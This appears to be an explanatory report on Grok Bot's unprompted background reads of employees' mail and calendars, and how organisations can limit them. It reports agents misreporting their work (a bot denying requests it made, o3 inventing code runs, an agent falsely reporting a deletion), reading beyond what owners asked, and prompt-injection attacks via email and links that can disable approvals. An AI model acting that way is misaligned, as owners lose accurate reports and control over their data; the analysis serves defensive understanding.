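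According to Ubergizmo, NewCore attributes the denial to the same design problem as the check-ins. In NewCore's account, the platform runs turns that the chat does not show, and the bot's answer reflects only what the chat shows. NewCore had some commercial incentive to call the bot deceptive, since a deceptive agent would be a stronger argument for buying a gateway than a poorly informed one. Its explanation is a little more credible because it did not do so.

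The model might have a standing instruction from the platform not to mention check-ins, perhaps to spare users a stream of messages about nothing. If it followed that instruction too broadly, it could mislead users by denying a check-in when asked about it directly, and the people who wrote the instruction would bear much of the responsibility. There is no evidence that such an instruction exists, but xAI could rule it out by publishing the relevant text.

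### A false statement and a lie

Most people use the word "lie" to mean a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. A sleepwalker who says in the morning that she never left her bed is wrong, but she isn't lying, because she believes what she says.

Whether a language model has beliefs is debatable, so a more practical question is what information was available to it when it answered. If the requests were in its context, "I did nothing" contradicted something the model could read, and calling it a lie would at least be reasonable. If they were not, the statement was false but not a lie. The second case is more likely on the present evidence.

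It was still a bad answer. If the bot had searched its records, "I find no record of any requests" would have been accurate even if the requests took place. "I did nothing" is a claim about everything the bot had done, including turns that it could not see. Finding no record would have justified that claim only if the bot's records were complete, which they were not for check-ins.

A more helpful answer would also have told the owner where the bot had looked and what it might have missed. The bot could have said, "I find no requests in this chat. I can also run in the background, and those turns may not appear here." She would then have known to check elsewhere, but the flat denial gave her a reason to stop looking.

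The difference matters more for Grok Bot than for an ordinary chatbot because xAI presents it as a teammate. In the launch post, SpaceXAI reported that early users felt they were "giving work to a highly capable teammate". Someone who asks a human colleague whether he opened her calendar last night may doubt his honesty, but she can usually assume he remembers. With a bot, she has a more basic reason for doubt, because it may have no access to the facts.

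A bot's denial is useful evidence only if the bot is more likely to say "no" when it has made no requests than when it has made some. Suppose a bot with no record of its check-ins says "no" 95% of the time in both cases. An owner who thought before asking that there was a 30% chance of unprompted requests should still think so afterward. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds for any bot whose answer does not depend on what happened.

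### Other agents that misreported their work

Researchers have found many false self-reports by AI models, but in most of those cases, unlike this one, the model had the means to give a correct answer.

In a well-known early case, a model invented actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, shortly before its release, and Chowdhury and colleagues described the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The researchers talked to the model themselves, had another AI system do so automatically, and searched the transcripts for false claims. The model had no tool for running code, but it often said that it had run some, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside the chat.

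In another conversation, a user asked o3 for a random 512-bit prime number. The model gave a number and said it had tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. It then said it could not recover the real prime because it had closed the program.

The o3 model claimed to have done work that it had not done, which at first sight is the opposite of the Grok Bot denying requests it had made. The o3 model could also have avoided its error, because its context contained no code tool or results from one.

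However, part of Transluce's explanation does apply to Grok Bot. Models like o3 write out private reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's software removed that reasoning from the context before the next turn. If the user then asked how the model had reached its answer, the model could no longer see its reasoning. Transluce's researchers suggested that it might be making up a plausible explanation instead. A Grok Bot asked about a check-in probably had the same problem, except that it could no longer see a whole turn.

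By 2026, researchers were finding similar problems in agents with real tools. In the study *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted over two weeks with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, file storage and persistent memory. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. One agent was asked to delete a confidential email but had no tool for doing so. It reset its own email setup instead and reported success, but the email was still on the provider's server.

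The OpenClaw agent knew what it had done but was wrong about the effect. It saw that the email was gone from its own machine and concluded, without checking, that it was gone from the server too. The Grok Bot seems to have made a similar mistake when it drew a conclusion about all its activity from one incomplete source. The study places such failures "at the interface between language, tools, memory, and delegated authority", and argues that existing safety tests are often too constrained to reveal them. The OpenClaw agent could have discovered its error by looking at the mailbox again, but it is unclear whether the Grok Bot had anything it could check.

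Neither Transluce's tests nor *Agents of Chaos* measured how often an agent wrongly denies something it did in a turn it cannot see. Transluce looked for invented actions, and *Agents of Chaos* is a collection of cases. The closest match to the Grok Bot is the o3 model after it lost its earlier reasoning, but the researchers' explanation for that case was only a hypothesis.

Cursor could test this explanation by adding check-ins to the history that the bot can read. If the bot then reported them correctly, the missing record would have been the main cause. If it still denied them, the problem would lie in the model or its instructions, and the case for calling the answer a lie would be much stronger.

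## How did xAI respond, and had it disclosed the behaviour?

xAI answered NewCore's report within a day, and within eight days administrators had a way to turn the check-ins off. Before the report, the company had told users that bots work while they are away and that bots use connected apps. None of its known texts plainly told them that a bot might try to read those apps when no person or routine had asked it to.

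### From the report to publication

NewCore wrote to Grok Bot support on 4 November. By NewCore's account, support replied the next day that the activity came from automatic background checks, and that neither users nor administrators had a setting to turn them off. This reply is the closest thing to an official explanation of the requests, and it supports Hoorvitch's view that the platform started the turns, which the gateway's log alone could not prove. As reported, it does not explain why the second bot tried so many apps or why the chat showed nothing.

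The value of the reply depends on who wrote it, because an engineer could have looked at the servers, whereas a bot might have had only the information in the public help pages. The page for SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* lists a company news post from 28 September about customer support. In it, xAI announced that it had rebuilt the support operation it shares with Cursor around Grok Bot, and now covered many more products without adding staff. A bot may therefore have drafted or even sent the reply to NewCore, though there is no evidence that one did.

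The "proactive messages" control appeared in Cursor's dashboard on 12 November. NewCore published its findings on 17 November, 13 days after its report to support. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, because those details can help attackers. That reason hardly applies here, since an outsider could not use Hoorvitch's findings to break into anything. By then, administrators could also stop the check-ins, if they knew about them.

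Two other security firms had different experiences with xAI that autumn. According to Kahan, Profero still had no substantive answer about its Grok Bot flaw more than two months after reporting it. The flaw was serious because it let an attacker copy the browser's cookies from a plain text file and plant a means of access that left no trace in the system logs and survived a change of keys. It was probably much harder to fix than a missing setting, so the two delays don't show which problem xAI took more seriously.

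Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reported on 12 November that xAI disputed Claroc's conclusions about how people publish apps with Grok Build and had taken 24 internal applications offline. xAI was evidently willing to contest security research in public that month.

### Who spoke for the company?

Ubergizmo wrote on 23 November that xAI had not responded to requests for comment. Other coverage includes a defence of the product that cites its documentation. Both accounts may be accurate, because the press office could have answered one reporter and ignored another, or a reporter could have taken the defence from the help pages or the support reply. Unless the defence comes with a name and a quoted statement, it is safer to treat it as an argument in xAI's favour than as the company's position.

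The product change is better evidence of what the company thinks. xAI or Cursor let customers opt out of check-ins but left them on by default. If the company had thought the check-ins were a mistake, it would more likely have suspended them.

### What the new control does

Team administrators can stop bots from running independent check-ins by switching off the control in the bot capabilities section of Cursor's dashboard. An employee who dislikes the check-ins has to persuade an administrator to turn them off. People who pay for their own subscriptions have no administrator, and the coverage mentions no equivalent setting for them.

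Administrators at companies on the Teams plan could now turn off Grok Bot's check-ins, but not Grok Bot itself.

"Proactive messages" is a poor name for a setting that affects whether bots read company email. It sounds like a notification preference, so an administrator could easily leave it on. The name could also mean that the setting stops only the messages to users, while the background turns continue. Ubergizmo says it stops the check-ins themselves, but nobody has published a test.

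If it does, routines still run, other bots on the account can still send messages that start work, and every connected app stays connected. Under the reported change, teams that leave the setting on get no history of past check-ins. The change also does not appear to let an administrator allow check-ins for the calendar but not for the mailbox.

xAI released the control eight days after NewCore complained, but may already have been developing it. Eight days is quick for a company to agree on a response, build it and release it, although a switch for an existing feature may take little work. xAI was also making Grok Bot available to Enterprise customers at about this time, and their administrators tend to want such switches. Even if the control was already in development, support could have truthfully told NewCore on 5 November that no such setting existed.

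On 23 November, SpaceXAI's main help page on approvals and privacy still did not mention check-ins or the new control. It explained how to turn off Auto Review, stop a bot from running commands on a laptop and disable hardware security keys. Its steps for removing a bot's access began with pausing or deleting related routines and later included disconnecting apps. Disconnecting an app should end a bot's requests to it through that connection, but it also ends the work the user wants done there. Users would not have learned from this page that their administrator could stop only the check-ins and leave their apps connected.

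### What users could have read beforehand

xAI edits its pages after publication, so the date on a page does not guarantee that its wording is equally old. The news list with the customer-support post shows this. Items dated 21 and 22 September already call the company SpaceXSI, a name it adopted only in October, so someone must have changed them later. Stored copies are more reliable, but they exist for only some of the relevant texts.

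The table compares the texts on the three facts a user would have needed to know.

| Text | Date | Bots work while the user is away | Bots use connected apps | Bots start without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post by SpaceXAI | 11 August | Yes | Yes | Yes, as something that develops over time |
| Approvals page by SpaceXAI | Copy from 23 October | Yes | Yes | Only through routines, triggers and other bots |
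| Onboarding message, as described by Ubergizmo | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notes on check-ins in the documentation and changelog, as described by Ubergizmo | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approvals page by SpaceXAI | 23 November | Yes | Yes | Possibly, under "other background work" |

The onboarding message told someone setting up a bot that it would keep working while she was away and would interact with her connected apps, which she would naturally have taken to mean for tasks she gave it. If she later found the notes on check-ins, she learned that the platform could wake the bot unprompted, but not that the bot might then open her mailbox. The term "check-in" would not have helped much, since it could also mean that the bot reviews its own notes or asks her how a project is going. To anticipate what NewCore recorded, she would have had to read both texts and combine them.

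Hoorvitch's complaint that the onboarding message quickly scrolls off the screen is fair but secondary, because a user who read the whole message would still not have known that the bot could start work unprompted. Users could also scroll back to the message if it remains in the chat.

The October copy of the approvals page came closest to listing what could start a bot. In it, SpaceXAI referred to "work that started without you" and gave as examples a routine, a trigger and a message from another bot. The words "such as" allowed for other causes, but a customer reading the page would not have learned that a check-in could start a bot. xAI's September article on persistent agents had also left out check-ins.

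By 23 November, the corresponding passage referred to a routine, an incoming message or "other background work". That wording is broad enough to include check-ins, and xAI may have chosen it after hearing from NewCore. But the company changed much else on the page that month. For example, it added instructions for bots shared by a whole team, and users' approval rules were now tied to their accounts instead of applying only on the desktop where they wrote them. One broader phrase in such a large revision is weak evidence of the company's reasons. Customers also can't tell from the phrase what the other background work is.

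The most important unknown is when xAI first published the notes on check-ins. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded the first set of Grok Bot documentation on 11 August, the day of the launch, and summarised its contents as messaging, approvals, connectors and routines. That one-line summary could easily have left out a brief mention of check-ins. If the notes were online in August, NewCore's employees had at least a hint before the requests began. If xAI added them after 4 November, they were part of its response rather than earlier disclosure. An archived copy of the changelog would probably show when they were added.

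xAI's best evidence that it told customers about this kind of initiative is its advertising. In the launch post, SpaceXAI described bots "picking up work before you need to ask" and knowing when something needed the user's attention. A careful reader could have worked out that this would involve some unprompted reading.

The same passage, however, describes initiative as growing over time, under a heading about trusting bots with more. A customer would expect to grant that trust in stages as she saw how the bot behaved. One employee quoted in the post used to check on the bots every 15 minutes before learning to leave them alone. Another praised a workflow that the bot had learned and now ran without review. Both chose to supervise less after giving the bots work, and their accounts would not prepare a new user for background checks that she could not see. An employee whose company already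 had Grok Bot switched on might never have read the launch post.

### Did the users agree to it?

The employees had connected the apps themselves, and connecting a mailbox includes permission to search and read it. Nothing in the coverage suggests that the bots tried to exceed those permissions. People who hire an assistant usually want the assistant to look at their calendar without asking each time, and anyone who thinks of Grok Bot in the same way will find the check-ins unremarkable.

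But permission to use a mailbox does not determine when the bot may use it. A human assistant has agreed duties, whereas the owner of the second Grok Bot had not agreed to any and had just turned down its offers of recurring work.

It is also unclear whose agreement should count. A work mailbox belongs to the company and contains messages from clients and colleagues. An employee who connects it to get help with a report is making a small decision about her own work, but a company would normally have its security or legal staff decide whether to give software continuous access to check the mailbox unprompted. On the Teams plan, where Grok Bot was on by default, those staff may never have had the chance to decide.

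xAI's defenders can also point out that these were only attempts to read. According to Ubergizmo, the bot asks for permission before it writes data or changes anything in an app. That is a real protection, but it depends largely on Auto Review, which users can turn off.

The rule that holds a routine's emails as drafts weakens this defence. It shows that xAI already distinguished work that began with a chat request from other work, at least for email that a bot sends from its own address. xAI could have made the same distinction for reading.

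Auto Review may have been able to distinguish requested searches from unprompted ones. In the version of 23 November, SpaceXAI states that Auto Review takes into account what users have asked for in their own messages, and that text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, does not count as their request. The user has not asked for anything during a check-in, so an unprompted search of her mailbox should have had less support than one she had requested. Yet 31 such requests reached NewCore's gateway. The rule may be newer than the requests, since the October copy does not contain this statement, and the employees may have had Auto Review switched off. If the rule applied at the time, it did not prevent these reads.

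xAI also had a suitable way to ask for consent. The first time a bot wants to run a command on the user's own computer, the chat asks whether to allow it always, once or never. The app saves an answer of "always" or "never", and an administrator can set a stricter limit for the whole team. All of this was in the October copy. A similar question about check-ins, such as "May your bots look through your connected apps when you haven't given them a task?", would have taken each user a few seconds. Anyone who liked the idea could have said yes and received exactly the same service.

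xAI might answer that many people, if asked, would refuse out of caution and miss help they would have come to value. Defaults do strongly influence what people use, and a new feature that starts switched off may never attract many users. But if xAI expects many users to refuse when asked, it cannot plausibly claim that they agreed by connecting their apps.

Failing to record the check-ins is harder to defend than failing to ask the customer first, because an assistant can take the initiative and still keep a list of what it did. xAI had reason not to fill the chat with reports of checks that found nothing, but it could have put them in a separate history, as it does for routines. It advises customers to keep "an action log for important decisions" and to review their active routines regularly, but a customer who did both would still not have found the check-ins.

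### Does it matter whether this is a bug or a feature?

Ubergizmo puts the question in its headline. The support reply fits Hoorvitch's view that the behaviour comes from the design, since the company built the automatic checks. Customers who object to them therefore have to ask for a different design or a setting. But the reply does not settle whether xAI disclosed enough, because a company can build a feature deliberately and still fail to tell people about it.

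The check-ins may also be a feature with bugs. The support reply covers the automatic checks in general, but it does not establish that xAI meant a bot to try every app after its owner had declined recurring work, or to leave nothing in the history. Any of this could be an oversight. xAI could say which behaviours it intended, and it would then have good reason to fix the others for every user, including those with no administrator to change a setting for them.

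Claroc's findings raised a similar question about Grok Build. Kahan explains that, by default, anyone with the link could open an app, and that the apps' addresses went automatically into public records of internet names, where a scanner could find them. The default and the public records may each have worked as designed, but together they exposed apps to strangers. A user who shared a link probably expected that only the recipients would have it.

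A more useful test in both cases is whether a reasonably careful user would have expected the result. By that test, xAI's disclosure before November was inadequate. The new control lets administrators turn off the check-ins, but it doesn't correct the inadequate disclosure, because teams that have never heard of the check-ins will leave them on. If xAI turned "proactive messages" off by default and explained the setting when asking people to turn it on, users who received the messages would at least have chosen to.

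## What could have gone wrong if the requests had been allowed?

If NewCore's gateway had let the requests through, copies of employees' messages and calendar entries would have gone from the apps to Cursor's servers. In many cases nothing more would have happened, since a bot can read a calendar, find nothing worth reporting and end its turn without harming anyone.

Allowing the requests could have led to serious harm only if something else had followed, such as another bot reusing the data, one of the companies behind Grok Bot keeping it, or text in an email steering the bot that read it. xAI's products had all these kinds of problems in 2026, although none is reported to have come from a background check-in.

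### What a read does

Reading a message can do harm even though the original stays unchanged in the mailbox. A bot that runs in the cloud can read a message only by obtaining a copy. The copy passes through Cursor's servers into the model's context, so whichever company runs the model receives it too.

That company may be one of xAI's competitors. In October, Musk said that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). If a bot uses Claude to search a mailbox, the text presumably goes from Google to Cursor and then to Anthropic. This is an inference from how the product works, and contracts between the companies may restrict what each can do with the text.

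A search can also return much more than the bot needs. An email thread often includes earlier replies from people who didn't expect anyone else to read them. Even the title of a calendar entry, such as "Redundancy consultation", can reveal a secret when it appears beside the invitees' names.

The text may disappear from the context when the turn ends, or the bot may save a summary to its memory, write a file on the cloud computer, or use the information in a request to another app. The companies that handled the text may also keep it in their logs for a time. If the employee later disconnects Gmail, she prevents new requests through that connection, but neither that nor deleting the original email erases the copies.

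After a silent check-in, an employee would not know even roughly what the bot had seen, as she would if she had asked it to summarize her inbox. If the bot drafted a report a week later that mentioned a colleague's salary, she would have trouble working out where the figure came from.

### Data can move between bots

Shane Mac, a chief executive, had connected Grok Bot to his bank account. In early October, after several agents shared one cloud computer, the bot exposed his balances and spending in his company's Slack, as Ancell reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (2026).

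The features that brought private finances and shared work together were only days old. On 26 September, xAI announced that users could link bank, card and investment accounts to Grok Bot, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). On 30 September, Musk shared a video introducing bots for whole teams, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026). The video also presented the finance feature, which uses Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts.

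Cybernews, which published Ancell's article, commented that Mac should have read the fine print. xAI's security documentation does warn customers not to rely on the separation between bots on one account. But someone who creates one bot for personal finances and another for team messages will naturally expect them to keep the two subjects apart, especially since each has its own memory.

Separate memories do little to protect data when the bots share files. Suppose a finance bot saves a monthly spending summary on the cloud computer. A second bot, writing an update for the team, looks through recent documents, finds the summary and quotes from it. Both bots have stayed within their permissions, and no outsider has broken in. Mac's data may have reached Slack by a different path, but these steps are enough to cause a leak of this kind.

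The requests NewCore recorded were all reads, so they could not have posted anything in Slack, but they could have supplied material for a later post. If the second bot's requests had succeeded within one turn, the model would have had text from several apps in its context at once, including some that only the owner was supposed to see. If the owner had also linked her bank account, the bot would presumably have requested data from it too.

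Grok Bot's approvals mainly cover data going out. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026), a guide for small teams, describes bots that stop for approval before sending, publishing, paying or deleting, which slightly overstates how consistently Auto Review stops. Even when an approval card appears, it prevents a leak only if the person reading it notices the private figure in the third paragraph of an otherwise ordinary update.

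A leak has more time to spread when nobody is watching the bot. Someone watching can delete a bad post within a minute, but a post made in the middle of the night may stay up until people start work. Saved files are a less obvious danger. A bot could save what it found during a check-in, and another bot could use the file weeks later in a task an employee requested. The employee would see the leak but would probably look for its cause in the later task.

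### The companies behind the bot can keep the data

People in a Slack channel can at least see a leak there, but customers are much less likely to notice when a vendor collects or keeps too much data, as users of another xAI product found in July.

That product was Grok Build, a command-line coding assistant. A security researcher found that it was sending entire code repositories to storage the company controlled on Google's cloud, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*. A repository holds all of a software project's files, often with a history of every change. In one test, the coding task needed 192 kilobytes of data, but Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times as much.

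The extra data mattered because repositories can contain database passwords and cloud service keys. Axios pointed out that even if the uploads were deleted, someone might already have seen those secrets, so developers might have to replace them.

The uploads appeared to stop shortly after the researcher published the findings, although users had not installed an update, which suggests that the company made a change on its own servers. The company said it never retained code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, which forbid a vendor to store their data. Musk promised to delete everything that other users had uploaded. When Axios reported the promise, it was still unclear how many people were affected, how long the company had kept the data, whether anyone had looked at it, and how customers could check that it was gone.

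The Grok Build incident shows that xAI had shipped a tool that took far more data than its task required, and that an outsider had to discover this. It does not show that Grok Bot copies whole mailboxes, because the two tools get data differently. Grok Build uploaded files in bulk from programmers' own computers, while Grok Bot requests data from apps through an interface that returns the results of a particular search.

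It also shows that a user's presence is not much of a safeguard by itself, since the programmers had started those tasks and were often at the keyboard. But they did know that the tool was running, and the researcher could measure the excess by comparing it with the task. In a check-in, nobody has asked for anything, so there is no task to compare with, and it is hard to set any limit on the number of emails other than zero.

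Grok Bot can use other companies' models, so those companies' retention rules also matter. Axios noted that Anthropic had begun keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days to support its safety work, even though several business customers had zero-data-retention agreements. The policy covered only those two models and did not necessarily apply to Claude Opus 5.5, which Musk named. Even so, a customer who wants to know how long a copy of an email is kept may have to check more than one company's terms.

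#### Did confidential data reach SpaceX?

In the weeks before August, Cursor's engineers found a potential problem with where data was going. Cursor was developing Grok Bot at the time, and SpaceX was still completing its purchase of the company. Staff then investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

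The concern is significant because it came from inside Cursor, where engineers could inspect systems that customers and outside researchers cannot see, although an investigation does not prove that any data arrived. Before the purchase, data sent to SpaceX would have gone to a separate company. Since 14 August the two have had the same owner, so customers depend more on internal rules about which teams may use which data.

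#### The Irish regulator's intervention

On 17 November, the day NewCore published its findings, news also emerged that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked X, Musk's social network, to stop training AI on information that Grok Bot had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed reporting by POLITICO. POLITICO reported that X had already used material about other people in training. In Germany, Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* also reported that X could not use third parties' data for the time being, though the two outlets may have relied on the same original story.

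The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since confirmed part of this account. On 4 December 2026, it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private message services. After discussions with the DPC, those companies committed not to do so. The DPC considers such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

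The DPC did not name X, Grok Bot or any other company or product. It described plans, whereas POLITICO reported training that had already happened. The two accounts could be about different data, since a bot can gather information about other people from many places besides private messages. The DPC's statement therefore supports the report that regulators were intervening over agents and training data that autumn, but it does not show what X did with material from Grok Bot.

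It is also unclear whether the reported suspension covered work accounts like those at NewCore. EconoTimes describes Grok Bot as X's agent, but xAI makes it and Cursor handles the data from connected apps. A promise by X might not bind Cursor in the same way.

The commitments the DPC describes concern training on private communications. They do not prevent an agent from reading a message or a company from storing it for another purpose. The DPC also obtained commitments from several companies about health data and other especially sensitive information, but is still discussing that subject.

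The concern about third parties applies directly to unprompted reads. A client who emails an employee probably doesn't know that the employee uses an agent. If the employee asks the bot to summarise the client's message, the employee at least knows that the bot has read it. If the bot reads the message unprompted during a check-in, neither person knows. The client might later ask the company which software processed the message, as European privacy law allows, and the company could give an incomplete answer in good faith.

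#### A different fault in Grok-built apps

The 35,578 apps that Claroc found open to the public were a separate problem. According to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), people had made them with a chat-based app builder that is also called Grok Build but is a different tool from the coding assistant behind the July uploads. Each creator had pressed "Publish", and the apps were exposed by public sharing settings, not by an agent that read someone's work apps without being asked.

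### Text in an email can steer the bot

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is supposed to read as text. If an employee asks for a summary of an email that contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants, the model has to treat that sentence as part of the email, not as an instruction from the employee. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and train models to handle it with caution, but a model can still mistake it for an instruction. An attack that exploits this confusion is called a prompt injection.

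Mailboxes are an obvious target because anyone who knows an employee's address can send her a message. A message that looks like an ordinary invoice could include instructions for an assistant to search for recent contracts and send them elsewhere. If the assistant complied, it would use the credentials the employee had delegated to it, and the apps would treat its requests as hers.

The best evidence about Grok Bot comes from Profero, whose researchers took over a bot's server with one injected instruction, as Kahan reported. Kahan does not say how the instruction reached the bot. It may not have come by email, although email is one way bots regularly receive text from strangers. The finding shows that an injected instruction can work, but not how often a hostile email would. To estimate that, researchers would have to send many different messages to bots with ordinary settings and count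 the results.

An attacker would not always need to go as far as Profero did. A hostile email might only get the bot to give its owner a false summary, for example that a supplier wanted payment to a new bank account. The bot would have read mail and written to its owner, as she expects it to do. An approval card need not appear, and the employee would make the mistaken payment herself.

Unprompted reading gives such attacks more opportunities. A bot that opens mail only on request may never open the hostile message, because its owner asks about a particular client or project. If a bot looks through everything new during a check-in, the attacker only has to get a message into the inbox and wait. The owner is also less likely to be watching when the bot moves from the invoice to the contracts folder.

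The owner's absence does offer some protection. An approval card from background work expires if nobody answers it, so a steered bot that needed consent could not send the contracts. If she had been at her desk, she might have pressed "Allow" out of habit. Her absence helps only when Auto Review requires approval and she has not already created a rule that allows similar actions.

In principle, Auto Review should detect a hijacked check-in more easily than a hijacked task, because a malicious search during a task may resemble the work the user asked for. But ordinary unprompted reads should also have looked suspicious, and they still reached NewCore's gateway.

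### Would the reads have been useful?

The requests might have been allowed, since they could have been useful. A bot that read its owner's calendar at six in the morning could have warned her that two meetings clashed while there was still time to move one. It would have needed to look before she knew there was anything to ask about. Email providers already scan every incoming message for spam, and few people would want to approve each check.

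A spam filter usually sorts messages within a service that already holds the mail. A Grok Bot copies the mail to other servers and has many tools for acting on it. Its mistakes could therefore do more harm, but this is also why it can do more than a filter.

xAI's own accounting department offers a fuller example. In Bains, Smerdon and Jenks's *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (2026), the company describes five bots that handle jobs such as checking contracts, preparing invoices and collecting payments. They work independently and involve a person when something needs human judgement or approval. According to xAI, this lets the department take on more work without hiring at the same rate. The company is promoting its own product, but the basic point is sound. A billing bot that had to ask before opening each contract would save very little time.

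McAteer had a bot check for new support tickets, and also asked Grok Bot to review posts on X and prepare a daily news briefing. Someone who wants such a briefing has good reason to let the bot read posts while they do something else. If it reads a few irrelevant ones, that does almost no harm.

Most successful reads at NewCore would probably have been just as uneventful, but the possible harm depends heavily on the account. A calendar full of routine team meetings contains little that could hurt anyone, while a mailbox at a security firm might include a customer's passwords or details of a flaw the customer has not yet fixed. A bot has to open the messages to find out whether they contain anything sensitive.

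The accounting bots and McAteer's bots also had assigned jobs, whereas the NewCore requests were not part of one. Bains and colleagues describe each bot's responsibility as "carefully scoped", so a manager who found the billing bot reading job applications would know that something had gone wrong. If the second Grok Bot's requests had succeeded, its owner would have had no assignment to compare with what it had read.

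## How can an organisation limit and record what an agent does unattended?

An organisation can refuse to connect an app, narrow or revoke the bot's permission, change the vendor's settings, or place a gateway in front of the app. It can also keep logs, which record what happened but don't prevent it. Some common precautions would not have affected NewCore's 31 requests. For example, read-only access would not have blocked any of them, because every request was an attempt to read data.

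### Leaving an app unconnected

According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), a bot "has no access by default" and reaches only the accounts its user signs it into. If NewCore's employees had never connected their mailboxes and calendars, the bots could not have sent the requests, but they also could not have summarised an inbox or found a free hour for a meeting. A company can limit this loss of function by granting access app by app, since a bot that edits documents may not need a mailbox.

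Administrators on the Teams and Enterprise plans can block a connector for every member, but the bot can still reach the service's website through its browser. SpaceXAI warns that blocking both routes also requires a network policy for the cloud computers, a control only Enterprise customers get.

A company could instead give the bot a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. SpaceXAI recommends service accounts where the app supports them. The company might share one team calendar with the account but no personal ones. An unprompted search would then find little, and the app would log it under the service account instead of an employee's. However, someone has to set up and maintain the account, and the bot can't answer "What's on my calendar?" unless the employee shares her own calendar too.

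### Narrower permissions

OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. An app requests a set of scopes when a user connects it, and the token it receives works only for the scopes the user grants.

Some scopes limit what a bot can read. Google Calendar has one that shows only when a person is busy, and Gmail has one that shows details such as the sender and subject but not the text of a message. Under the calendar scope, a successful check-in would have returned blocks of busy time without titles or guests, so the bot could not have told its owner which meeting to prepare for.

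An employee usually can't choose such a scope herself, because the app's developer decides which scopes to request. The employee may be able to decline some of them, but she can't substitute a narrower one.

Apps also differ in how finely they divide access. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a study for the identity software company Okta, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) examined MCP servers. On the remote servers they assessed, agents received the same access as the users who authorised them. With Atlassian's server, an administrator could not let agents edit wiki pages without also letting them change tickets, and could not keep them out of particular projects.

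Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* lists four levels of tool access for MCP servers: all tools, read-only tools, a custom selection, or none. The read-only level would have let all 31 requests through, while a custom selection might have excluded mailbox search. It is uncertain whether these levels apply to Grok Bot, because SpaceXAI describes that product's policy only as allowing or blocking whole connectors.

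### Token lifetimes and revocation

An OAuth access token often lasts about an hour. The service may also issue a refresh token, which the app exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. A mail routine that runs every morning with the laptop closed needs a refresh token or something similar.

A short lifetime therefore protects mainly against theft, because a stolen access token soon stops working, while a thief may be able to use a fixed key for months. Many products still rely on fixed keys. Of the outside plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot that Winterford and colleagues examined, 75% supported long-lived keys and only 5% supported OAuth. The requests in NewCore's report, however, came from software that the employees had authorised. That software could presumably have obtained a new token each time, so short-lived tokens alone would probably not have stopped any of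 the 31 requests.

If the owner of the second bot had revoked its access to every app after the fourth offer, the requests 15 hours later would have failed for lack of valid credentials. She would then have had to sign in to each app again before giving the bot its next task. SpaceXAI advises users both to uninstall the connector in Grok Bot and to revoke its authorisation in the app itself. An Enterprise administrator can also terminate an employee's cloud computer, but this stops only current work and leaves the bots' access in place.

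Okta's *New AI release highlights* describes another option, a token exchange that authorises offline agents on demand instead of keeping a session open for them. This would limit check-ins only if the system issuing the tokens could distinguish a check-in from a routine, or referred the request to a person.

### Settings in Grok Bot

The "proactive messages" control is the most direct remedy because it leaves the connected apps available for work the employee wants. Several other settings affect the bot's instructions, its requests or the model itself.

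| Setting | Who can use it | Effect on an unprompted calendar read |
|---|---|---|
| Personal "Ask first" rule | Every user | Shows an approval card, which expires after 30 minutes |
| Team Rule | Administrators on Teams and Enterprise | Tells the model not to read, but does not block it |
| Blocked connector | Administrators on Teams and Enterprise | Refuses the read, along with any the employee requests |
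| Team Auto Review rule | Enterprise administrators | Shows a card, under a rule the employee cannot delete |
| Network allowlist that includes MCP servers | Enterprise administrators | Refuses the read if Google's address is not on the list |
| Inference hook (beta) | Enterprise administrators | Can stop the model from running |

An employee can write the rule "Ask first before reading my calendar" without anyone's help, but it will also interrupt her when she has just asked for her schedule. She could limit the rule to reads she did not request, but Auto Review would then have to determine which reads those were. Her rules also stop working if she turns Auto Review off.

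Enforcing Auto Review matters most for Team Bots, which several colleagues share. In chats where nobody can answer an approval card, Team Bots run without Auto Review unless an Enterprise administrator requires it.

By default, the network allowlist covers only the cloud computers. Keeping Google off the list does not block the Gmail connector unless an administrator also turns on "Apply to MCP servers". The list works by internet address, and Google Calendar and Google Drive share one, so allowing Drive also allows the calendar's address.

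Before the model runs, an inference hook sends the text meant for it to a server the customer controls. That server could refuse a check-in before the bot read anything, if something in the text identified it as a check-in. If the text includes the platform's own instructions, the hook might also show the customer what the bot was told to do and whether it had a record of the owner's refusals. New hooks start in a mode that only records what they would have refused.

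### Approval at a gateway

A separate gateway runs outside the vendor's product, so it keeps working when the product's own settings fail. AAIF, the foundation that oversees MCP, described a demonstration against ChatGPT by security researchers at Zenity Labs. With one malicious link, they could create a persistent agent, attach connectors the user had already authorised, and disable approvals.

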